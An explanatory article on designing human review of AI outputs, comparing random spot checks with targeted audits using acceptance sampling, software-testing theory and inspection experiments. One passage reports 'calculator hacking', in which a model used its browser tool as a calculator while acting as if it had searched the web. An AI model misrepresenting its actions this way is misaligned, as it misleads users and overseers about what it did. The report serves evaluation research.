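# Designing Verification Around Failure Mechanisms Rather Than Sampled Outputs

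## What random spot checks and targeted audits can each show

Organisations that use AI systems to answer questions, summarise files or draft documents often have people check some of the output, but those people seldom have time to check all of it. They can do a random spot check, in which they review outputs drawn at random from everything the system produced, or a targeted audit, in which they review outputs chosen because they involve a known trigger of failure. The trigger might be a very long input, a question on a rare subject, a citation in the answer, or a search that returned no relevant document.

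The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, allows an auditor to test every item in an account, take a sample, or select specific items, for instance because they are "suspicious, unusual, or particularly risk-prone" or have a history of error. Software testers have argued about whether to sample or target specific cases since at least the 1980s, and much of the theory comes from them.

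### Errors, failure mechanisms and triggers

Errors, failure mechanisms and triggers are easy to confuse. An error is a wrong output. A failure mechanism is the process that leads a system to make a certain kind of error. A trigger is an observable feature of an input or output that sets off a failure mechanism or shows that one is present.

A hash table stores each record in a numbered slot, which the program computes from the record's key, such as a customer's name. Two names sometimes give the same slot number, which is called a collision, and the program needs extra code to keep their records apart. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, mention a programmer who worries about collisions and turns out to be right, because the program usually fails when one happens. Suppose it fails by writing the newer record over the older one, so that a clerk who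 looks up Ms Ito gets Mr Braun's account. The error is the wrong account on the clerk's screen, the failure mechanism is the overwriting, and the trigger is a pair of names that share a slot. Someone testing with ordinary names may see nothing wrong for weeks, while a tester who knows about the problem can work out many colliding names in advance and test with those.

*Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) examines two years of failures that customers encountered in a large operating system. It defines a trigger as the catalyst that turns a dormant fault into a failure, and distinguishes it from the symptom. The same trigger can cause a frozen screen, an error message or a crash, and different triggers can cause the same symptom. An invented citation in an assistant's answer is a symptom in this sense, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the assistant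 lacked a document or knew too little about a rare subject.

Reviewers of AI output need a slightly wider definition of "trigger" than Chillarege and Bassin's, because often they have only a visible feature of the output to guide them. A citation need not cause an error, but it shows where an invented citation could be. Reviewers should also expect some errors to have no useful trigger, like the failures Chillarege and Bassin classed as "normal mode" because they needed no special conditions.

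The mechanism is the least certain of the three. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) points out that "the fault" has no unique identity even in a conventional program. Programmers identify a fault by the change that made the failure go away, but many different changes would have done so, and two debugging teams can therefore produce different lists of faults for the same program. With a language model there is usually no line of code to change, so a named mechanism is a hypothesis about why certain outputs go wrong. A reviewer can, however, count the trigger group, meaning all outputs that carry a given trigger.

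### What the review is for

People review an assistant's answers for different purposes, and a review designed for one purpose can be nearly worthless for another. Someone deciding whether to keep the assistant in service wants to know what share of its answers are wrong in ordinary use. Someone repairing it wants to find as many and as varied wrong answers as possible, and cares little whether they are typical. Someone with a finished batch, perhaps a month of answers or a set of contract summaries, has to decide whether to let other people rely on it.

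Acceptance sampling is the branch of statistics used to decide whether to accept a batch. The US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War, when inspectors had to test some bullets to reduce the risk of malfunctions in battle but couldn't fire them all and still have any to ship. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook, explains that an inspector draws items at random from a lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. The main purpose is to decide whether the lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate how good it is.

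Someone estimating a rate or clearing a batch wants what Hamlet and Taylor call confidence, while someone making repairs wants to find failures. Hamlet and Taylor regard this distinction as central to judging any testing method, and it depends on which inputs the tester uses. Confidence in a program's daily performance comes only from tests that mimic the operational distribution, the mix of inputs that a system receives in ordinary use. A tester looking for failures is right to choose unusual inputs, but the results don't show how the program typically behaves. After programmers fix the faults that these tests exposed, a clean run of the same tests means very little, because the tests were good at finding faults that no longer exist.

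Confidence also requires more evidence than most people expect. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a tester needs about 4.6 million successful runs on inputs from the operational distribution to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs. One successful test in each of 100 carefully designed classes of input supports only the conclusion that the program fails less than about once in 25 runs. Designing the classes cleverly does not close that gap, though it may affect how many failures the tests find.

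Frankl and colleagues later called the two activities debug testing and operational testing. According to them, debug testing works if the tester's beliefs about the bugs are true, but even then it can waste effort on failures that hardly ever occur in use. If the test inputs match use, operational testing tends to find the most frequent failures first and also provides an estimate of reliability. Frankl and colleagues rank a bug only by how often it causes a failure and ignore the consequences, which is a serious omission for anyone worried about rare disasters. For those, Hamlet and Taylor favour targeting, despite their scepticism. A catastrophic failure may be so infrequent that users discover it too late, and they see no way to attack it except with tests built to provoke it.

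Developers of language models now publish both kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, reports a harassment score of 0.822 on difficult prompts built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly, so nearly 18% of the responses were unacceptable. For conversations resembling ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that its checks would flag about 0.056% of turns as potential harassment. The rates differ by a factor of roughly 300, though the counting methods may not match exactly. Both can be correct because the first rate covers only hard cases, while the second estimates how often potential harassment would be flagged in ordinary use.

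### A month of answers

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers in a month and 300 of them are wrong. The base rate, the share of all outputs that contain an error, is 3%. Reviewers have 40 hours and can check 10 randomly drawn answers an hour, so they read 400 answers and can expect to find about 12 errors. Yield is the number of errors found per hour of reviewer time, including time spent building the audit. Random sampling takes almost no preparation, so the yield here is about 0.3 errors per hour. Recall is the share of all errors that a review finds, here 12 out of 300, or 4%.

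Some of the answers carry a known trigger, and the errors are concentrated among them:

| | Answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger group | 1,500 | 180 | 12% |
| All other answers | 8,500 | 120 | 1.4% |
| Whole month | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

The lift of a trigger is the error rate in its trigger group divided by the base rate. Here it is 12% divided by 3%, or 4. Real reviewers do not know any of these figures when they start. Fixing them in advance lets us compare what a review would report with the truth.

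For simplicity, the example counts wrong answers rather than the false statements in them, and it treats all wrong answers as equally serious. Counting individual statements instead can change the result considerably. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims in each response.

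The other simplification is to assume that a reviewer recognises every error. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, includes in "nonsampling risk" the chance that an auditor examines a document and fails to notice a misstatement in it. Examining every document does not remove that risk. Reviewers also mark acceptable outputs as errors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and traced the low score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policy permits.

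### What 400 random answers can show

Twelve errors in 400 answers give an estimate of 3%, which happens to be exactly right. Another draw from the same month might contain 7 errors, or 17. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty, and the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of answers checked. With p = 0.03 and n = 400 the interval runs from about 1.3% to 4.7%. The Wilson interval, a refinement that behaves better when errors are few, runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. So after 40 hours of work the reviewers can put the number of wrong answers in the month somewhere between roughly 170 and 520. "95%" describes the procedure: over many repeated draws, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. The width shrinks with the square root of n, which makes precision expensive. Halving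 the interval takes 1,600 answers and 160 hours. The size of the month's output, on the other hand, hardly matters, and 400 answers from 10 million would give nearly the same interval as 400 from 10,000.

The approximation breaks down when the reviewers find no errors, since an observed error rate of p = 0 gives an interval of zero width. Surgeons face this problem when they report a series of operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them of a formula credited to Hanley and known as the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, for n greater than 30. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly drawn answers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly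 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For 400 answers without an error, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%. A spot check that finds no errors is therefore still compatible with about 75 wrong answers in the month. It does rule out an error rate as high as the one in the example month, where the chance of drawing 400 correct answers is about 1 in 200,000.

A team that wants to clear a month's answers for use has to set a decision rule before checking any of them. It might accept the batch if a random sample of 400 answers contains no more than six errors. A month with 1% of its answers wrong would then pass about 89% of the time, and the month in the example, with 3% wrong, about 4% of the time. Whether those odds are good enough depends on the harm from accepting a bad batch and the harm from holding back a good one. As NIST points out about acceptance sampling, users learn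 very little about a batch's error rate from knowing only that it was accepted.

The same algebra gives the chance of meeting a rare fault at all. In the conventional failure-rate model that Hamlet and Taylor use, a program fails at rate θ, and n independent tests from the operational distribution reveal at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If a fault spoils 1 answer in 1,000, or about ten a month, a random sample of 400 answers has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰) of including at least one spoiled answer. In about two months out of three, the reviewers will work their 40 hours without seeing an example of the fault.

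| Share of answers affected | Chance that 400 random answers include one | Random answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | about 30,000 |

Reviewing 3,000 answers at ten an hour takes 300 hours. A reviewer who finds only one odd answer among a dozen ordinary mistakes may not recognize that it belongs to a pattern.

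Random checking can turn up a kind of error that nobody had thought of. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a uniform sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They found that an automated audit of such replies would have exposed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release, where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. A reviewer working from a list of known triggers would not have found this behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call the evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about when they ran the test.

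It also took automated reading on a scale that human reviewers cannot match. In the later GPT-5.4, calculator hacking appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 live responses, so a spot check of 400 responses has about a 13% chance of including at least one case. Much larger samples have the same problem with rarer failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance works out to just under 10%.

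These calculations assume a random sample of the outputs that matter. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic. They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the rate they later measured was about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the live product. Reviewers who sample from a test copy of an assistant, or from whichever logs are easy to export, also risk drawing a random sample from the wrong population.

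### What a targeted audit leaves unknown

Now let the reviewers in the example check the entire trigger group, however many hours that takes. They find all 180 errors and know the error rate in the group exactly: 12%. The base rate for the month is

0.15 × 12% + 0.85 × r

where r is the error rate among the other 8,500 answers, none of which they have read. If r is zero, the base rate is 1.8%. If r is 1.4%, the base rate is 3%, as in the example. If r is 12%, so is the base rate, and the supposed trigger has a lift of 1 and is no trigger at all. The reviewers would have found the same 180 errors in every case. Their audit does establish a floor, since at least 180 of the month's 10,000 answers are wrong, but it sets no useful ceiling. Only a look at the remaining answers can supply r, after which the reviewers can weight the two parts by size and recover the base rate.

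The PCAOB makes this a rule for accountants, stating that results from specifically selected items "cannot be projected to the entire population". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about its tests of how a model treats users under 18. It says that the tests concentrate on difficult cases and that readers should not take the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in typical use. OpenAI adds, about its tests for misaligned behaviour, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

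A better score on hard cases may not mean fewer errors in use. Williams and colleagues compared a representative sample with difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For categories of forbidden content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between one model and the next, they checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change. The representative sample was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, barely better than chance. The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only nine such categories over a few releases, but the gap is wide enough that a team should not report progress on its hardest cases as progress in general.

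The complete check of the trigger group did well at finding errors, with a recall of 60%. The other 120 errors, 40% of the total, lie outside the group, so checking the group more carefully cannot find them. If the team corrects the 180 wrong answers and checks all 1,500 answers in the group again, it will find no errors. Applying the rule of three to that result would put the month's error rate below 0.2%. The true rate is 1.2%, six times as high, and the estimate is wrong because the 1,500 answers were not a random sample of the month's answers.

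## Calculating when targeting finds more errors per hour

In the example month, answers in the trigger group are wrong four times as often as answers in general, but a targeted audit would find errors less than four times as fast. Answers with a trigger often take longer to check, because the reviewer has to look up a citation or read a long document. Someone also has to identify the trigger and pick out the answers that have it before the review can start.

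### Yield and the break-even point

If a share p of the answers that a reviewer checks are wrong, and each check takes m minutes, the reviewer finds on average

60 × p / m

errors an hour. A random check takes 6 minutes and 3% of the answers are wrong, which gives 0.3 errors an hour. Suppose that a check in the trigger group takes 8 minutes. With 12% of those answers wrong, the reviewer finds 0.9 errors an hour, or three times as many.

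Set-up time reduces the hours available for checking. If the team has H hours and spends S of them on set-up, the targeted audit finds 0.9 × (H − S) errors, while the random spot check finds 0.3 × H. With 40 hours and a set-up of 10, reviewers can check 225 answers in the trigger group and can expect to find 27 errors, against 12 from random checking. Including set-up time, the audit finds 27/40, or about 0.68, errors an hour. The two strategies find the same number of errors when set-up takes about 27 hours, since targeted checking in the remaining 13 hours or so also finds 12.

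The general condition for targeting to win is

S / H < 1 − T / L

where L is the lift and T is the time for a targeted check divided by the time for a random one. Here T is 8/6 and L is 4, so set-up can take up to two thirds of the hours. The answer is sensitive to both numbers:

| Case | Error rate in trigger group | Minutes per targeted check | Errors per hour of checking | Longest set-up worth paying for in 40 hours |
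|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12% | 8 | 0.90 | about 27 hours |
| Lift falls to 1.3 | 3.9% | 8 | 0.29 | none |
| Targeted check takes three times as long as a random one | 12% | 18 | 0.40 | 10 hours |
| Targeted check takes four times as long | 12% | 24 | 0.30 | none |

With a lift of 1.3, the targeted audit finds fewer errors per hour than the random one even if set-up takes no time, because the higher error rate doesn't make up for the longer checks. Even a lift of 4 gives no advantage once a targeted check takes four times as long as a random one.

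Teams can spread set-up time over several months. If the same triggers serve for three months of 40 hours each and the lift stays at 4, set-up in the original example can take up to 80 hours before targeting finds fewer errors than random checks. The lift may fall, though, because the team will presumably try to repair whatever the audit finds. Reviewers can also run out of answers in a small trigger group. The group of 1,500 answers would take 200 hours to check, but a group of 150 would take only 20, after which the reviewers would need another trigger or have to return to random checks.

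### Random testing against partition testing

Software testers who debated sampling and targeting mostly counted test cases rather than hours. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to two books. In 1978, Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for the final testing of a program. A year later, Myers called it "probably the poorest" way to design tests. The main alternative was partition testing, in which the tester divides all possible inputs into groups and runs at least one test from each. The groups might be based on the function the inputs use or the path they take through the code.

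Partition testing checks every group, including those that nobody suspects, whereas a targeted audit checks only groups with a known trigger. Many of the disappointing results for partition testing come from spreading the tests so widely.

Researchers have used two measures to compare the methods. If the tester runs nᵢ tests in group i, and a share θᵢ of the inputs in that group cause a failure, then the expected number of failures is

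n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + … + nₖθₖ

and the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ₁)ⁿ¹ × (1 − θ₂)ⁿ² × … × (1 − θₖ)ⁿᵏ

The yield is the expected number of errors found divided by the hours spent. Most of the debate concerns the chance of finding at least one failure. That measure suits a programmer who will stop, fix the fault and test again, but is much less useful to a reviewer correcting a month of answers.

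Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation in 1984. Hamlet and Taylor describe the model as having 25 or 50 groups of inputs, with one partition test in each, compared against the same number of random tests. Each group had a 2% chance of failing on more than 98% of its inputs and otherwise failed on less than 4.9% of them. Partition testing always tested every bad group, yet it did only slightly better than random testing. With 25 groups, 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 partition tests. A partition test is therefore worth running only if it takes less than about 1.28 times as long as a random test, including its share of the time spent dividing up the inputs. The ratio comes from counting tests because the simulation did not measure time.

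The result depends on how Duran and Ntafos assigned sizes to the groups. They chose each group's share of the inputs without regard to its failure rate, so a bad group was as likely to be large as small, and random tests often hit it. Hamlet and Taylor varied the proportion of bad groups and how consistently they failed, again measuring effort by the number of tests, and found that random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They also noticed that programs in Duran and Ntafos's model failed on about 4% of inputs, far too often for released software.

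In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) examined when partition testing is efficient. In their model, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, random testing and partition testing use the same number of tests, each drawn independently and uniformly at random from the whole domain or the chosen group, respectively. Partition testing does well when it gathers the failure-causing inputs into at least one group with a high failure rate. If the groups have low failure rates and get too few tests, it can be many times weaker than random testing.

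Testing one input from each group can work much better or worse than testing at random. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs, ten of which cause failures, and the tester has time for two tests. Two random tests have about a 2% chance of finding a failure. The tester could instead divide the inputs into groups of 10 and 990 and run one test in each. If the ten bad inputs make up the small group, the tester is certain to find a failure. If they are all in the large group, the chance falls to about 1%, because the test in the small group cannot find one. A reviewer who checks one answer from each of 50 departments runs the same risk when nearly all the answers, and all the errors, come from one department.

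Weyuker and Jeng found that running equal numbers of tests on groups of equal size is safe even without knowledge of the failures. The chance of finding at least one failure is never lower than with random testing, and it is the same if the failures are spread evenly across the groups. Chen and Yu later extended this guarantee to groups of unequal size, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size, and proved that no other allocation is safe for every program. The guarantee holds because random testing avoids failure on each test with probability 1 − θ, an ordinary average over the groups, while proportional testing replaces this with a geometric average, which is never larger.

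The gain from proportional allocation is usually small. Chen and colleagues report an experiment on published programs with deliberately planted errors, in which the tester divided the inputs into as many equal groups as there were tests and ran one test in each. Compared with random testing, this raised the chance of finding a failure with a fixed number of tests by about 7.5% on average and 27% at best. The expected number of failures is the same under both methods, so any time spent forming the groups lowers the expected number found per hour.

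To find more failures per test, the tester has to favour the groups that fail more often. *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* (Leung, Tse and colleagues, 2000) calls this "follow-the-crowd". If groups with higher failure rates also have a larger share of their inputs tested, the expected number of failures is at least as high as with random testing. If the order is reversed, it is no higher. The tester needs to know only the order of the failure rates, and the paper suggests, for instance, that groups involving more complex functions may fail more often. This result concerns failures per test. To find more errors per hour, a reviewer should rank groups by error rate divided by minutes per check. A group with an 8% error rate and 4-minute checks yields 1.2 errors an hour and beats the trigger group in the example, despite its lower lift.

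### When failure rates are uncertain

Weyuker and Jeng treated each group's failure rate as a fixed number. In 1999 Gutjahr treated the rates as uncertain, which is closer to a tester's real position. In one version of his model, the tester expects the same failure rate in every group, but the true rates vary independently around that expectation. Partition testing is then at least as likely as random testing to detect a fault, and with k groups it can be up to k times as likely. The two methods are equally likely to detect a fault when the rates are certain to be equal, which is the worst case for partition testing.

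Suppose there are ten groups of inputs, and each group has a 1% chance of failing on every input and a 99% chance of failing on none. One group supplies almost all the inputs. Ten random tests will nearly always land in that group, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. One test in each group has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) if the groups fail independently. If a single cause made all ten groups fail together, testing ten of them would be no better than testing one.

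However, the expected number of failing tests is 0.1 under either method. The random tester usually finds nothing but occasionally sees ten failures at once. Partition testing makes the tester more likely to notice a problem, but in this example it finds no more failing cases per test on average. Nair, James and colleagues (1998) also defend partition testing in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* and argue that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong.

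### Why narrow groups win

Hamlet and Taylor's simplest calculation shows why broad groups make so little difference. If a program fails on 1 input in 1,000, and its inputs are divided into 50 equal groups with all the failures in one group, that group has a failure rate of 5%. One test in each group then has a 5% chance of finding a failure, compared with 4.9% for 50 random tests. The group with the failures still contains so many good inputs that a single test will probably miss the bad ones. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that the number of equal groups must be of the same order as 1/θ, where θ is the program's failure rate, before partition testing has a significant advantage. Here that is about 1,000 groups. Even in this model's best case for partition testing, random testing is about 63% as effective.

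Targeting helps more when the groups are small and the tester has good reason to suspect them. Hamlet and Taylor simulated programs with "hidden" groups that random tests seldom reach. In one simulation, 1% of the inputs in the hidden groups caused failures, and partition testing had an 18% chance of finding a failure, compared with 0.025% for random testing. The advantage disappeared when the hidden groups failed no more often than the program as a whole, and below that rate partition testing did worse, so a group's rarity alone doesn't justify testing it heavily.

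The groups did not have to fail uniformly, either. Partition testing lost at most 22% of its effectiveness when Hamlet and Taylor widened the range of failure rates in the hidden groups from 90–100% to 20–100%. They found it more useful to identify a few groups with failure rates far above the average, even if many of the inputs in them cause no failures, than to try to make all the inputs in a group behave alike, as earlier theorists had done.

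Hamlet and Taylor proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program that are likely to fail. Suspect routines include one with a history of failure, one written by the least experienced programmer, one that needed major changes after a late inspection, and one that makes its designer uneasy. A tester who would normally run N random tests to cover a routine might run 5N on a suspect one. They offered this as advice derived from their model, and said that empirical studies would have to validate the theory.

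"Legal questions" may be too broad a group to help a reviewer, while "answers citing a case that the search did not return" may be narrow enough. But a narrow group contains a limited number of errors. If 50 answers in the example month have a 60% error rate, a lift of 20, reviewers can find all 30 errors among them in under 7 hours. Including 10 hours of set-up, the yield is high, at about 1.8 errors an hour, but the other 270 errors in the month are outside the group.

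### Böhme and Paul's bounds

In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) ask how slow a highly effective testing method can be before random testing becomes more efficient. They use proofs and simulations that assume a time for each test, and they did not time real tests or human reviewers.

Their model starts with an "error-based partition", which divides the inputs into k groups. Within each group, either every input reveals the same error or no input reveals an error, so one test is enough to check the whole group. The tester does not know in advance which groups contain errors.

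A random test takes one unit of time and may land in a group that the tester has already tried. The systematic method always picks at random from the untried groups, but each test takes c units because of the extra analysis. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and c is 3, a systematic test takes 30 milliseconds.

Böhme and Paul define "confidence" as the share x of all inputs that belong to groups already tested. It is a measure of coverage and has nothing to do with the 95% intervals used for random spot checks. After n units of time, the systematic method has covered n/(ck) of the inputs on average. Random testing has covered

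1 − [p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ + p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ + … + pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ]

where pᵢ is the share of inputs in group i. The systematic method advances at a steady pace. Random testing starts quickly and slows down as more of its tests fall in familiar groups.

With 100 equal groups and c = 2, random testing has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time, and the systematic method has covered 40%. Both reach 80% at about 160 units. For a large number of equal groups, the largest c at which the systematic method reaches coverage x first is about −ln(1 − x)/x, which is 2.0 at 80% coverage, 2.6 at 90% and 4.7 at 99%.

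Real groups vary in size, so Böhme and Paul look for a limit that holds whatever the sizes are. Let u be k times the share of inputs in the smallest group. In the long run, the share that random testing has not yet covered is at most about u × e^(−nu/k), where e is about 2.718. The systematic method needs xkc units of time to reach coverage x. Substituting that time for n, and setting the uncovered share to 1 − x, gives a limit on c of

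ln(u / (1 − x)) / (xu)

This expression is largest when u = e(1 − x), and its value there is

1 / (e · x(1 − x))

At 90% coverage the bound is about 4.1, so if a systematic test takes more than 4.1 times as long as a random one, random testing should reach 90% first. Even below that ratio, systematic testing may still be slower to reach 90%, because the bound is for the case most favourable to it. At 99% the bound is about 37, but when Böhme and Paul simulated programs with 1,000 groups and four different distributions of group size, the real limit never exceeded 7.

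A second bound applies when the tester wants as many different errors as possible in a fixed time n̂. If z of the k groups contain errors, the systematic method finds zn̂/(ck) of them on average. Random testing finds at least z[1 − (1 − q)^n̂], where q is the share of inputs in the smallest group with an error. Comparing the two shows that the systematic method can keep up only if

c ≤ (n̂ / k) / [1 − (1 − q)^n̂]

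The number of errors z cancels out, but small groups make a large difference. Böhme and Paul give the example of a program with a million paths, the rarest of which is taken by one input in 100 million. They treat each path as a target, with one hour available and 10 milliseconds per random test. The bound on c is then about 100, so random testing is sure to be the better choice only if a systematic test takes more than about a second. In their most uneven simulation, where most groups were tiny, 10,000 random tests found fewer than 3 of 20 errors on average.

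Because random testing finds new groups quickly at first and slowly later, Böhme and Paul designed a hybrid. It starts with random tests and records when it finds each new group. After each discovery, it fits an exponential curve to those times to predict the wait for the next one. It switches to systematic testing when the predicted wait exceeds c, because a systematic test would then be expected to find a new group sooner. With equal groups, the switch happens after random testing has found a fraction 1 − 1/c of them, which is 50% when c = 2 and 80% when c = 5.

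In theory, the hybrid finds any given number of groups at least as fast on average as either method alone, if c is known and constant and switching takes no time. In their simulations, Böhme and Paul used a simpler rule, switching when the time since the last discovery exceeded c², or 25 random tests without a new group when c = 5. The hybrid matched or beat the better method in nearly every case, falling slightly behind for a while only when the group sizes were most uneven. Reviewers could divide their hours the same way, by tracking how long it takes to find a new kind of error.

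### Where the model fails for language models

Böhme and Paul count distinct kinds of error, so a second failure from the same group adds nothing to their total, whereas yield counts every wrong answer. In the example month, random checking keeps finding about 0.3 wrong answers an hour while plenty of unchecked answers remain, even after new kinds of error have become scarce. The hybrid's switching rule therefore suits a team looking for new kinds of error to repair, but it is a poor guide for a team that wants to correct as many answers as possible.

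The model also assumes that an input that fails once will always fail. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. This matters little when reviewing an answer someone has already received, since the reviewer can check that exact text, but it is a serious problem for a team that rules out a whole group of questions after one correct answer.

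The assumption that groups are uniform is even less realistic. In the example's trigger group, 12% of the answers are wrong, so a single check has an 88% chance of missing the problem. A reviewer needs 24 random checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At 8 minutes each, those checks take more than three hours, but the model includes time for only one.

Other assumptions favor targeted testing too much, even for conventional software. Böhme and Paul acknowledge that no practical method knows the true error-based groups, and that new tests often take longer to produce as the easy cases run out. Both problems reduce how long a targeted test can take before random testing becomes the better choice. Reviewers of a language model have the same problems, because they have to guess at the groups and will probably try the obvious triggers first.

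Before set-up, the break-even time for a targeted check is the time for a random check multiplied by the lift, which in the example is 6 × 4 = 24 minutes. Multiplying by the 4.1 from Böhme and Paul's bound instead gives about 25 minutes, but the two results are close only because the lift happens to be 4. With a lift of 2, the break-even time would fall to 12 minutes while the bound stayed the same, so it would be a mistake to use the bound to decide how long a targeted check can take.

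## What experiments on software inspection and testing found

The calculations so far take the error rate and the minutes per check as given and assume that reviewers notice every error they read. Since the 1980s, software engineers have run experiments to see how many faults (mistakes in a program or in a document that describes the program) people find in a limited time.

In most of these experiments, everyone examined the same document or program, and the experimenters varied the instructions. They compared directed with undirected reading but didn't test whether targeted selection of material works better than random selection. If directed readers find more faults, that shows the value of knowing what to look for, but a team can't use that result to decide which answers to pull from a month's output. Many of the experiments also count faults per session, which, unlike yield, leaves out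 the hours spent writing the instructions.

### One class of fault per reader

In a software inspection, several people read a document separately, note the faults they find, then usually meet to pool their notes. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, tested whether readers do better when each looks for a different class of fault. If all the readers look for everything, they may duplicate work in some places and leave gaps in others. The readers were 48 graduate students in teams of three. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and published the results in 1998 under the same main title.

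Each team inspected two requirements specifications. One described a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator (24 pages, 42 known faults), and the other described a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). The faults came from the original documents or from adapting them for the experiment, and none were planted. Readers had up to two hours for each document.

Ad hoc readers received only a list of fault types. Checklist readers also received detailed questions from industrial checklists, such as whether all the interfaces are clearly defined. Scenario readers each followed a set procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. The table gives the average share of known faults that a team reported.

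| Readers and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Student teams found 51% of the faults with scenarios and 35% with the other two methods. Professionals found 38% with scenarios and 21% with the other methods. Reviewers did no better with the checklist, then the standard method in industry, than with no method, and the professionals did significantly worse. Porter and Votta had argued that checklist questions are too general and give readers no concrete way to answer them.

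Porter and Votta estimated that the three scenarios together covered less than half of the known faults. The student teams using them still found slightly more than half, so they must have noticed some faults that no scenario covered.

These results count faults per session. If all three professionals in a team used their full two hours on the water-level document, they found about 3 faults per hour of reading with scenarios, 1.7 ad hoc and 1.2 with the checklist. These rates exclude the time Porter and his colleagues spent writing the scenarios, and the team meetings, which took up to two hours and on average produced no net gain in faults found. Professionals first noticed 5.0% of the faults in a meeting, but teams failed to record another 6.7% that a reader had already found.

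The evidence from professionals is thin, since six teams carried out only four inspections with scenarios. In those inspections they found 27%, 31%, 38% and 55% of the faults, and the lowest figure equals what the ad hoc teams achieved on the same document. In both experiments, teams that began with scenarios had to keep using them, because their members could not be expected to forget the procedures. Porter and Votta therefore couldn't rule out that those teams had better readers. The specifications were also shorter than most industrial ones and were written largely in a formal notation that few companies used.

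Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio ran an independent replication, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (1997). They compared the same three methods using the original team's materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped. They had trouble using the materials in their own setting, which they attributed to differences in culture and skills. They did confirm that meetings don't raise the detection rate.

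The procedures may have suited the readers Porter and his colleagues wrote them for and worked less well for others. Porter and Votta suspected that each organisation would have to develop its own scenarios. A team that writes a procedure for checking citations, for example, should try it with its own reviewers before assuming it will help.

The low detection rates also affect the calculations for AI output. If reviewers notice only a share d of the errors they read, the number found per hour of checking becomes

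60 × p × d / m

where p is the error rate and m the minutes per check. When d is the same in a random spot check and a targeted audit, it cancels out of the comparison. Reviewers who know the trigger may notice more, however. Suppose that d is 38% in the trigger group and 21% in random checks, borrowing the professionals' figures purely as an illustration. In the example month, the longest set-up worth paying for would then rise from about 27 to about 33 of the 40 hours.

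Finding no errors is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss some. If reviewers notice half of all errors and record none in 400 random answers, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.5%, not 0.75%. Reviewers probably miss fewer errors in one short answer than in a 24-page specification, but a team can only find out how many its reviewers miss by having a second person check some of the same answers or by planting known errors.

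### Reading in order of importance to users

Scenarios divide the work by type of fault and treat all faults as equally important, whereas usage-based reading gives priority to the faults that would hurt users most. The reader works from a list of use cases, which describe how someone carries out a task with the system. The reader traces the use cases through the design in order of importance, comparing the design with the requirements, until the list or the time runs out.

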